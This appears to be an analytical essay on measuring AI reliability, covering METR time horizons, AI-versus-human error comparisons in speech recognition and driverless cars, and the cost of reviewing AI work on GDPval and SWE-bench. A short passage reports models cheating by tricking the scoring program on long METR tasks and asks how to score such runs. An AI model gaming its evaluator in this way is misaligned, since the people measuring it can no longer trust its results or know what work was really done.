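In METR's first results, from March 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Two horizons with a constant ratio always have the same doubling time, even if one is five times as long as the other. The ratio can also vary somewhat without much effect on a long trend. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon grew from a few seconds to about an hour, roughly ten doublings. A fall in the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 25% to 9% reduces the growth of the 80% horizon by about one and a half doublings.

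Over shorter periods, the choice of success rate matters a great deal. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold, doubling every 3.9 months, while the 80% horizon grew 1.8-fold, doubling every 10.6 months. These figures rest on two models with wide margins of error, so they are not good estimates of a trend. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours suggests that the 80% measure has since partly caught up. METR still describes the two trends as very similar.

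Published doubling times for the 50% horizon also depend on the task suite and the starting year, as METR showed when it introduced the second suite.

| Models included | Original suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Measured growth is faster on the second suite because older models have shorter horizons on it and newer models have longer ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The horizon grew 16-fold between these two models on the original suite and 59-fold on the second. METR attributes the difference to new tasks that probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

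Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for error in each task's human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people who set the times were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error by the same factor on every task would change all models' horizons by the same factor, so the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

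METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

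The 80% horizons of 2025 ran from 15 to 27 minutes, a range in which human time only weakly predicts how hard a task is for an AI. The increase from 15 to 27 minutes is therefore a poor measure of progress. The 50% horizons of the same models were all above 30 minutes, where the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing horizons with charts that show how well human time predicts difficulty, particularly as task suites gain longer tasks.

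### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, has quoted the objection that a 50% success rate is far too low for unsupervised work. METR agrees that a time horizon doesn't show what people can safely delegate. One of its researchers adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can automate. Even if the AI needs human help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

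Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that people overinterpret even the 80% figures because the tasks are unrealistic. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work, including that very few of its tasks have penalties for mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often try something else, but the same mistake on a company's live system might make the task fail. An agent with an 80% success rate on METR's tasks could therefore succeed less often at work.

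Despite such objections, METR has practical reasons to stop at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. According to METR, these tasks would also have to be very short. Based on METR's average slope, the 99% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 18 seconds. Such short tasks are hard to design. They are also hard to time reliably, because a person's time depends heavily on how fast they read the instructions. METR adds that its choices of method would affect the results much more at this level.

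METR responds to calls for a stricter measure by saying that the trend at higher success rates should look similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% do. This is a reasonable expectation about the rate of growth, but it doesn't reduce the gap between the horizons. It also assumes that the curves keep roughly the same steepness, which they did not in 2025. The calculation that gave Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of 7 seconds gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 38 seconds. This would mean that the 99% horizon fell between the older model and the newer one, while the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold. The extrapolation is more likely to have failed than the 99% horizon is to have really declined, but horizons at METR's two published success rates are not enough to determine what happened at 99%.

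### Long tasks and cheating

The 50% horizon is also hard to estimate for the best models, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and these models now complete most of the suite. METR's second suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. This narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes, which is still wide.

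METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If people take half as long as estimated on the other 26, the horizons of the strongest models could be overstated by up to a factor of two. The horizons of older models would hardly change, because those models fail nearly all long tasks. Progress would therefore seem faster than it was, and METR acknowledges that errors of this kind could have distorted its view of the acceleration in 2025.

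Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee writes that it is unclear whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR researcher David Rein told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

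Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts in which the model cheats. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours (almost seven weeks of full-time work), depending on that decision. When a horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the success rate on a few long tasks determines it. On a curve with METR's average slope, an 11-hour horizon corresponds to a 42% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon corresponds to 92%.

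The choice between the two scores depends on the purpose. An employer would normally count an agent that tricks the scoring program as a failure, since the work remains undone. Someone measuring the model's capability may not, because the agent might also have been able to do the work honestly. Neither scoring method shows how often such agents would have succeeded honestly.

### The November 2026 update

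METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original.

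Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is within the 89 to 131 days that the second suite gave for recent years. This agreement is some evidence that the earlier growth was not just a product of an exhausted suite, though longer tasks again raise the problem that METR has to estimate how long humans take.

Results were weaker where success depended on judgement. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

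Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The method works well when a program can check an answer immediately, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction and learns a year later whether it was a good one. METR had earlier found a gap of this kind, as agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

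Time horizons are difficult to calculate for this sort of work. If none of an AI's designs is useful, its success rate is zero, so there is no curve from which to read a 50% or 80% horizon. If some designs are useful, the result depends on who judges them. A doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies only to tasks that resemble the ones METR can score. A milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires the judgement of a top researcher, could take much longer to reach than this trend suggests.

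### Work in which length matters less

A time horizon is useful when success rates fall clearly as tasks get longer. MIT FutureTech, a research group, studied thousands of workplace tasks and found that success fell only slowly with length. Success also declines fairly gently on OpenAI's own research tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Starting from 46%, a decline at METR's average slope would give 32% for the longer tasks.

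The choice of success rate matters even more when the curve is flat. The table compares two imaginary AIs that both have a 50% horizon of two hours. One has METR's average slope, and the other has a slope about a third as steep.

| | METR's average slope | Flatter slope |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 2-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 14% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | About 1 minute |
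| 50% horizon if success on 2-hour tasks rises to 60% | 3.2 hours | 7.7 hours |

The AI with the flatter curve is better at long tasks, but its 80% horizon is about one-twentieth as long as the other's. If its success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%, its 50% horizon almost quadruples. Anyone following only the 50% horizon would see a sudden leap, even though workers giving the AI two-hour tasks would see just one more success in every ten.

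For such work, forecasters can avoid these distortions by stating the success rate on tasks of a typical length. Saying that a system succeeds at 60% of two-hour office tasks is clearer than saying it has a horizon of 7.7 hours, and an employer can compare that rate directly with how often people succeed at the same tasks.

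## Comparing AI and human error rates

An AI that succeeds at 60% of two-hour office tasks could be better or worse than the people who do them now, depending on how often those people succeed. METR has measured this for software work by paying people to attempt the same tasks it uses to test AI models.

### METR's human testers

In METR's first paper, human testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks lasting a minute or more, and their success rate on the longer tasks was often below half. METR applied its time-horizon calculation to these results and found that the testers had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. It had expected about eight hours, since it paid testers for up to eight hours of work on each task.

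Taken at face value, this means AI overtook the testers in 2025, when GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR thinks the human figure is artificially low, partly because it paid testers bonuses for success, which gave anyone who got stuck a reason to guess or to give up and move on to a more promising task. Suppose a tester believes four more hours on a hard task would bring a 40% chance of a $300 bonus, which is worth $30 an hour. An easier task offers a 90% chance of $150 for two hours' work, or about $68 an hour. The tester can expect to earn more by switching, and METR then records a failure on a task the tester might have finished. Other testers lacked the expertise for a task, or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

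Some of the human failures may still be relevant, because METR concedes that AIs could fail for the same reasons on certain tasks, such as those that require guessing. When METR examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, it attributed 16 of them to abandoning the task too early. METR counts such runs against the AI but excludes people's abandoned attempts when it calculates task lengths. Unlike a person, an AI does not quit to take a better-paid task, which is a reason to treat the two differently, but an employer gets no finished work in either case.

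Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers, which is fair for part of the data. METR employees timed the 66 shortest tasks, and the longer tasks with human times had an average of only three or four successful attempts each. Most testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they were not typical. But METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be even faster.

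### Success rates at the same task length

A fixed 50% threshold is a poor test of human-level reliability on long tasks. The curve that METR fitted to its testers gives them a 21% success rate on 16-hour tasks. An AI with a 35% success rate on those tasks would beat the testers and still miss the threshold. Some analysts therefore propose comparing AI and human success rates at each task length. Each logistic curve becomes a straight line if it is written in terms of the odds of success:

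ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the task length in minutes, α sets the success rate on one-minute tasks, and β is the drop with each doubling of length. The AI's line crosses the human line where

log₂ *t* = (α for the AI − α for people) / (β for the AI − β for people)

For METR's testers, α is 2.55 and β is 0.39. For GPT-5, α is 4.1 and β is 0.58, so GPT-5 is more reliable on short tasks, but its reliability falls faster as tasks get longer. The lines cross at a task length between four and five hours, and the testers are more reliable on tasks longer than that.

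The table shows success rates calculated from these curves. It also includes a hypothetical group of stronger testers who do as well as METR's testers on one-minute tasks but succeed on half of the 16-hour tasks.

| Task length | METR's testers | Stronger testers | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 74% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 63% | 38% | 53% |
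| 16 hours | 21% | 50% | 16% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 beats METR's testers at every task length in the table. Its success rate falls almost exactly as slowly as theirs as tasks get longer, so the two lines don't cross until 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That crossing point is meaningless as a measure of ability, because a tiny error in either slope would move it enormously. Against the stronger testers, Opus 4.5 falls behind on tasks longer than about 36 minutes.

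Comparing AI and human error rates at each task length matches "as reliable as a human" better than a fixed threshold does, but it needs better data on human performance. Nobody knows which group of testers is closer to well-motivated engineers. The human curve for the longest tasks is also largely an extrapolation, because METR's testers had to stop after eight hours.

### Counting failed human attempts

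Human failures also affect AI time horizons. Suppose one engineer finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. METR uses only the successful attempts, so it counts this as a two-hour task, the geometric mean of one and four. Counting the failed attempt as six hours, though finishing would have taken longer, would raise the mean to 2.9 hours, and an AI that solved the task would be credited with solving a longer one.

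In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises AI horizons by 28–47%. METR's original figure of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 would become roughly 370 to 425 minutes. Whether the adjusted figure is more accurate depends on why people stopped. A tester who quits after an hour because the task looks hopeless might have needed twenty hours, so even the higher figure could be too low. Attempts by testers who never had the right expertise arguably don't belong in the comparison, and including them makes the task look too long.

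An unusually fast or slow group of testers could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 289-minute horizon could really be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. METR's published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. Including random error in those times widens the intervals by 14%, but this doesn't account for a group that is unusually fast or slow overall.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

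To compare error rates fairly, researchers have to give people and AIs the same tasks under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues propose. In practice, the tasks or conditions often differ in ways that are easy to miss.

The choice of tasks can favour either humans or AI. METR checked that at least one person could complete every task, and it dropped very short tasks that more than one tester failed. Both steps remove tasks that people do badly on. METR also mostly writes tasks that current models can't yet do, which counts against AI.

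People may also know more about the work than the AI does. METR gave external contractors several real problems from one of its software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the project. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both got full marks. On a harder one, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and produced a repair that still needed changes. The AIs succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An AI could therefore match a newly hired engineer and still be far behind the engineer who wrote the software.

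People and AI systems also need the same tools for a fair comparison. METR barred most of its human testers from using AI but allowed it for those doing its eight-hour machine learning tasks, and warns that this may have raised their scores. An employer in 2026 would probably compare an AI working alone with a person who uses AI, which is a harder standard than comparing it with someone who doesn't.

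People's error rates depend on their incentive to be careful, because care takes time. METR paid its testers extra for finishing faster than others, which would be an unusual incentive for an accountant, for example. A good comparison would give testers about as much reason to check their work as employees have, and would give people and AIs the same opportunities to ask questions, try again and correct mistakes. In METR's shortest fill-in-the-blank tasks, people could keep trying until they got the answer right. None of its tasks involve conversation with another person, although employees routinely ask colleagues to clarify instructions. This omission treats people and AIs equally, but it hides any difference in how well they recognise that they need to ask.

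Finally, the same standard has to apply to AI and human results. For the problems from its own project, METR had maintainers grade the AIs' and the contractors' repairs on a single scale, from "needs a fundamental rewrite" to "can be used as it is". This avoids comparing AI work that passes an automated test with human work that a demanding reviewer has accepted.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, gives an example of a stronger human baseline. Its 24 human participants had directly relevant research experience and were each paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best attempt on each task served as the human baseline.

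Beating the better of two experts is a high bar, and an AI that does so on only a third of tasks may already be as good as they are. If the AI and the experts are equally good and the quality of each attempt varies independently, the AI's attempt is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three. Against the average of many experts, the same AI would win about half the time. METR uses this kind of average for its eight-hour machine learning tasks.

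Developers need to report these choices because the comparison depends heavily on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for the human participants' performance statistics and an explanation of how developers recruited them. If a human baseline would be illegal, unsafe or too costly, developers should say so and provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgement.

### Speech recognition and the disputed human figure

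Speech recognition had an early dispute over human parity. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. The standard tests in 2016 were two sets of recorded English telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk freely.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong et al., 2016) reported that a Microsoft system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% whose origin was unclear, so the Microsoft group measured the rate again. It used a commercial transcription service, where one person typed each call and a second person corrected the text.

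Five months later, Saon and colleagues (2017) at IBM published *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They used three transcribers, had another person check their work, and reported the best result.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
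| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

By IBM's figures for human error, Microsoft's system had not reached parity on either set, and it made about 60% more errors than the best transcriber on CallHome. Both companies used the same recordings, so the dispute was about which people to compare the system with. Microsoft measured the service a customer would ordinarily buy, while IBM measured what careful professionals can achieve. In August 2017, Microsoft reported that a newer system had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber.

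Switchboard also gave the systems an advantage because most of the test speakers appeared in the training data. Parity on telephone calls is also weak evidence of parity on other speech. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from five companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a difference that an average over all speakers would have hidden.

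### Driverless cars

Driving offers far more data on human errors, because the police record crashes and governments estimate how many miles people drive. A fair comparison still takes a lot of work. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a driverless taxi that stays in the city would look unfairly dangerous next to a national average.

Reporting rules also bias the comparison. American companies have to report even minor contact involving their driverless cars, while many drivers never call the police after a small collision. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and about a third of crashes with injuries go unreported. If police record three injury crashes per million miles, the real number is about 4.5. An analysis that uses the unadjusted police figure underestimates how often people crash.

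*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, matched human crash data to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo's cars operated. It focused on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are harder to leave unreported. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars. Waymo's online figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

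The Waymo study is much stronger evidence than METR has for software, though Waymo's own employees did the analysis and chose where the cars drive. Its 56.7 million miles are still too few to compare death rates. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'.

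The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk drivers, who are involved in about three in ten American road deaths. A self-driving car that only matched this average would therefore be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Whether it had reached human reliability would depend on whether the definition meant the average driver or the sober, attentive one.

### Why equal error rates can hide unequal risks

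Suppose an insurance company's clerks process 100,000 claims a day and get 1% of them wrong, about 1,000 a day. An AI also averages 1%, but it makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and misreads every claim on the other day because the claim form has changed. If the company can correct 2,000 mistakes a day, it can keep up with the clerks' mistakes, but it needs 50 days to correct those from the AI's one bad day. The average error rates are the same, but all copies of the AI fail together. Shared errors like these also weaken majority voting.

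Driverless cars have made shared errors of this kind. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an unusual angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software in both cars made the same wrong prediction about how the pickup would move, though two human drivers could also have made the same mistake.

AI errors can also be stranger than human ones. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Most drivers would have realised that someone might be under the car. Errors like this are hard to anticipate because people judge what a system can do partly by what a person with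 similar skills could do. A manager knows to supervise a new or exhausted employee more closely, but an AI may solve a difficult problem and then fail at an easy one without any such warning.

AI and human errors can differ in severity even when they are equally frequent. If each human error costs $100, while 95% of the AI's errors cost $50 and the other 5% cost $20,000, the AI's average error costs about $1,050, more than ten times as much. METR's tasks cannot measure this difference because very few of them penalize a single mistake. METR says it designed them this way partly to reduce the cost of collecting human baselines.

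Human errors, like AI errors, can be correlated and harmful. Drunk-driving crashes are concentrated at night and at weekends, and a misleading form can lead a whole department to make the same mistake. Human and AI errors can also be alike. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) found that speakers who were hard for Microsoft's system to transcribe tended to be hard for human transcribers too. People who tried to tell the two sets of transcripts apart did little better than chance.

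Organisations have also had a long time to adapt to human errors, for example by limiting lorry drivers' hours and requiring two people to sign large payments. They can do the same for AI once they know how it fails. A driverless taxi company can keep its cars off the road in weather they handle badly, and an insurer can keep claims on a new form away from its AI system. Corrections also spread more easily among AI systems than among people. Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet within about a month of the collisions with the pickup, but nobody could retrain every human driver that quickly.

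This works best for errors that are already known, and a new model can make different ones. In METR's sample of failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had failed in 12 of 31 cases. o1 did this in only 2 of 32, but the number of cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. A company that had built its safeguards around GPT-4's repetition would have been watching for a mistake that was much less common in o1's failed runs, and could have missed the one that had become more common.

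## Checking AI work instead of requiring reliable AI

A company that cannot predict how an AI will fail can still use it if someone checks each result before it takes effect. When checking is cheap, even an AI that fails most of the time can save money. A milestone that requires AI to do a job for less than people cost can therefore be met long before the AI is reliable.

### The break-even success rate

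In the simplest arrangement, the AI tries a task once, a person checks the result, and a person does the task by hand if the result is bad. Let *A* be the cost of the attempt, *V* the cost of verification, *H* the cost of doing the task by hand and *p* the AI's success rate. Every task costs *A* + *V*, and the failed share, 1 − *p*, costs *H* on top, so the average cost is

*A* + *V* + (1 − *p*) · *H*

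This is lower than *H* whenever *p* is above (*A* + *V*)/*H*.

Suppose a task costs $300 by hand, an AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $75, and a person does the task whenever the AI fails. Using the AI breaks even at a success rate of 85/300, or about 28%. At 46%, OpenAI's estimate for its own agents on tasks of two to four hours, the average cost is 10 + 75 + 0.54 × 300, or $247. That is 18% less than doing every task by hand, even though the AI fails more than half the time.

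The break-even rate rises quickly as checking gets more expensive.

| Cost of checking | Break-even success rate | Average cost at 46% success | Average cost at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3% | $172 | $70 |
| $75 | 28% | $247 | $145 |
| $150 | 53% | $322 | $220 |
| $225 | 78% | $397 | $295 |
| $300 | None | $472 | $370 |

In the last row, checking costs as much as doing the task, so using the AI loses money even if it never fails. This can happen with a financial forecast if the only way to check it is to build it again. The company then has to do the work by hand or use the AI's work unchecked, which requires a reliable AI. Checking one forecast in ten would show how often the AI is wrong, but would leave any mistakes in the other nine.

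A person who rejects a result can also ask the AI to try again. If attempts are independent, repeating until one passes costs (*A* + *V*)/*p* on average, or $185 at a 46% success rate. The break-even success rate is still 28%, because below it each attempt costs more than it saves on average.

A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, which makes retrying less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so with extra attempts the model solved most of the tasks it had failed at first.

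### Mistakes that the checker misses

The calculation so far assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the AI succeeds 80% of the time and the checker catches 90% of its errors without ever rejecting good work. Out of 100 results, 80 are good and 20 are bad. The checker catches 18 of the bad ones and accepts 82 results, of which 2 are wrong, or 2.4%. If the checker catches a share *c* of errors, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

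(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With the same checker, 10.5% of accepted work contains mistakes if the AI succeeds 46% of the time, and about 20% does if the AI succeeds at the break-even rate of 28%. For 99% of accepted work to be right, the AI must succeed 91% of the time if the checker catches 90% of errors, but only about 50% of the time if the checker catches 99%.

Missed errors also cost money. At an 80% success rate, with the prices above, the company redoes 18 tasks in 100 and pays an average of $139 per task, saving $161. Two tasks in 100 contain a missed error, so the saving disappears if each one costs more than about $8,000. The saving would remain, however, if an unchecked employee also got 2% of tasks wrong, because the losses would be the same.

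People can be poor at catching errors when an AI has suggested an answer. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, and the radiologists would have made some mistakes without them. If a checker caught and rejected only 45% of errors, an AI with an 80% success rate would still leave mistakes in about 12% of accepted work.

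Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues found a similar effect among management consultants on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who used it. The consultants with AI were using it to do the work rather than formally reviewing its output, but they too had to notice that a plausible answer was wrong.

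### GDPval and the cost of review

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on work they had done, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which, though the style of some work may have revealed which model produced it. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

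The professionals needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages, while an expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues first calculated the savings for the AI's work alone. They then calculated them for a process in which the AI makes one attempt, someone reviews it, and a person redoes the task if the AI's work was not better than the professional's. A savings factor below 1 means that using the AI was slower or more expensive than working without it.

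| Model | Success rate | Speed gain, AI alone | Speed gain with review and redoing | Cost gain, AI alone | Cost gain with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

GPT-5's cost advantage falls from 474-fold to 18% once an expert has to review its work, because the attempt is then only a small part of the total cost. Even if the AI never failed and cost nothing, review would limit the gains to work that is 4.2 times cheaper and 3.7 times faster than without AI. Larger gains would require cheaper review or no review.

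These figures may understate GPT-5's value, because the method counts usable work as a failure if it is worse than the professional's. When other experts graded a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called the work acceptable but subpar. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, which suggests at most 18% of all its results were unfit for use. The method also assumes that a person starts from scratch after a failure, and it leaves out the review that a professional's own work normally gets.

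Other omissions favour the AI. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its results, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, and the calculation leaves out the cost of these failures. If reviewers missed one in ten of them, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed case would cancel the $54 saved on each task. The formula also ignores the time needed to write prompts that give the full context, as these did. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their length and left the model to work out the rest.

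Scores have risen a lot since then. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At a success rate of 84.9% and the same review costs, the formula implies that work is about 2.6 times cheaper with AI than without it. This probably overstates the savings, because the newer scores count ties with the professional as successes, while the cost calculation was based on wins.

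OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra in September did not include GDPval. The company has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor, but the formula can't be applied to a gain without the underlying score.

High GDPval scores don't carry over to every kind of office work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on their benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, a sector where the best models had come close to the professionals on GDPval. At GDPval's review costs, using an AI that succeeded on 12% of tasks would lose money.

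### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Software developers can replace much human checking with automatic tests, but a program that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people responsible for it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check each solution. An AI submits its solution as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

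METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, using the standards they apply in their normal work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told which solutions were human. They accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

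Some solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR is more confident that the gap is large than it is in the exact horizons, because the tasks vary little in length. It found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. METR's earlier study, in which its own staff reviewed work on 18 larger tasks, had found a similar gap.

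Suppose an AI passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those solutions, so its true success rate is 30%. For the $300 task, with a $10 attempt and a $75 review of every solution, the average cost is $295, which saves only $5. If the tests run first and people review only the solutions that pass, the average cost falls to $265. Automatic tests are therefore useful as a cheap first filter even when passing them isn't enough for a solution to be accepted.

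The gap may also help explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in METR's early-2025 trial. The best AIs at the time passed the tests on 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. If maintainers would have accepted half of those solutions, the true success rate was 20–26%, below the break-even rate in the $300 example. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models do speed developers up, though METR now considers that trial design unreliable.

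The maintainer study is limited because the AIs had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study also dates from September 2025. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults in the AIs' work. A reviewer who dislikes the style of a working solution can also repair it instead of starting again. If an average repair cost $60 instead of the full $300, using an AI with a 30% success rate would bring the cost down to $127 per task.

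Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one solution may reject other valid ones. METR found this on 1 of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests. Each such error makes a company pay for work the AI had already done correctly.

### Long tasks that are cheap to check

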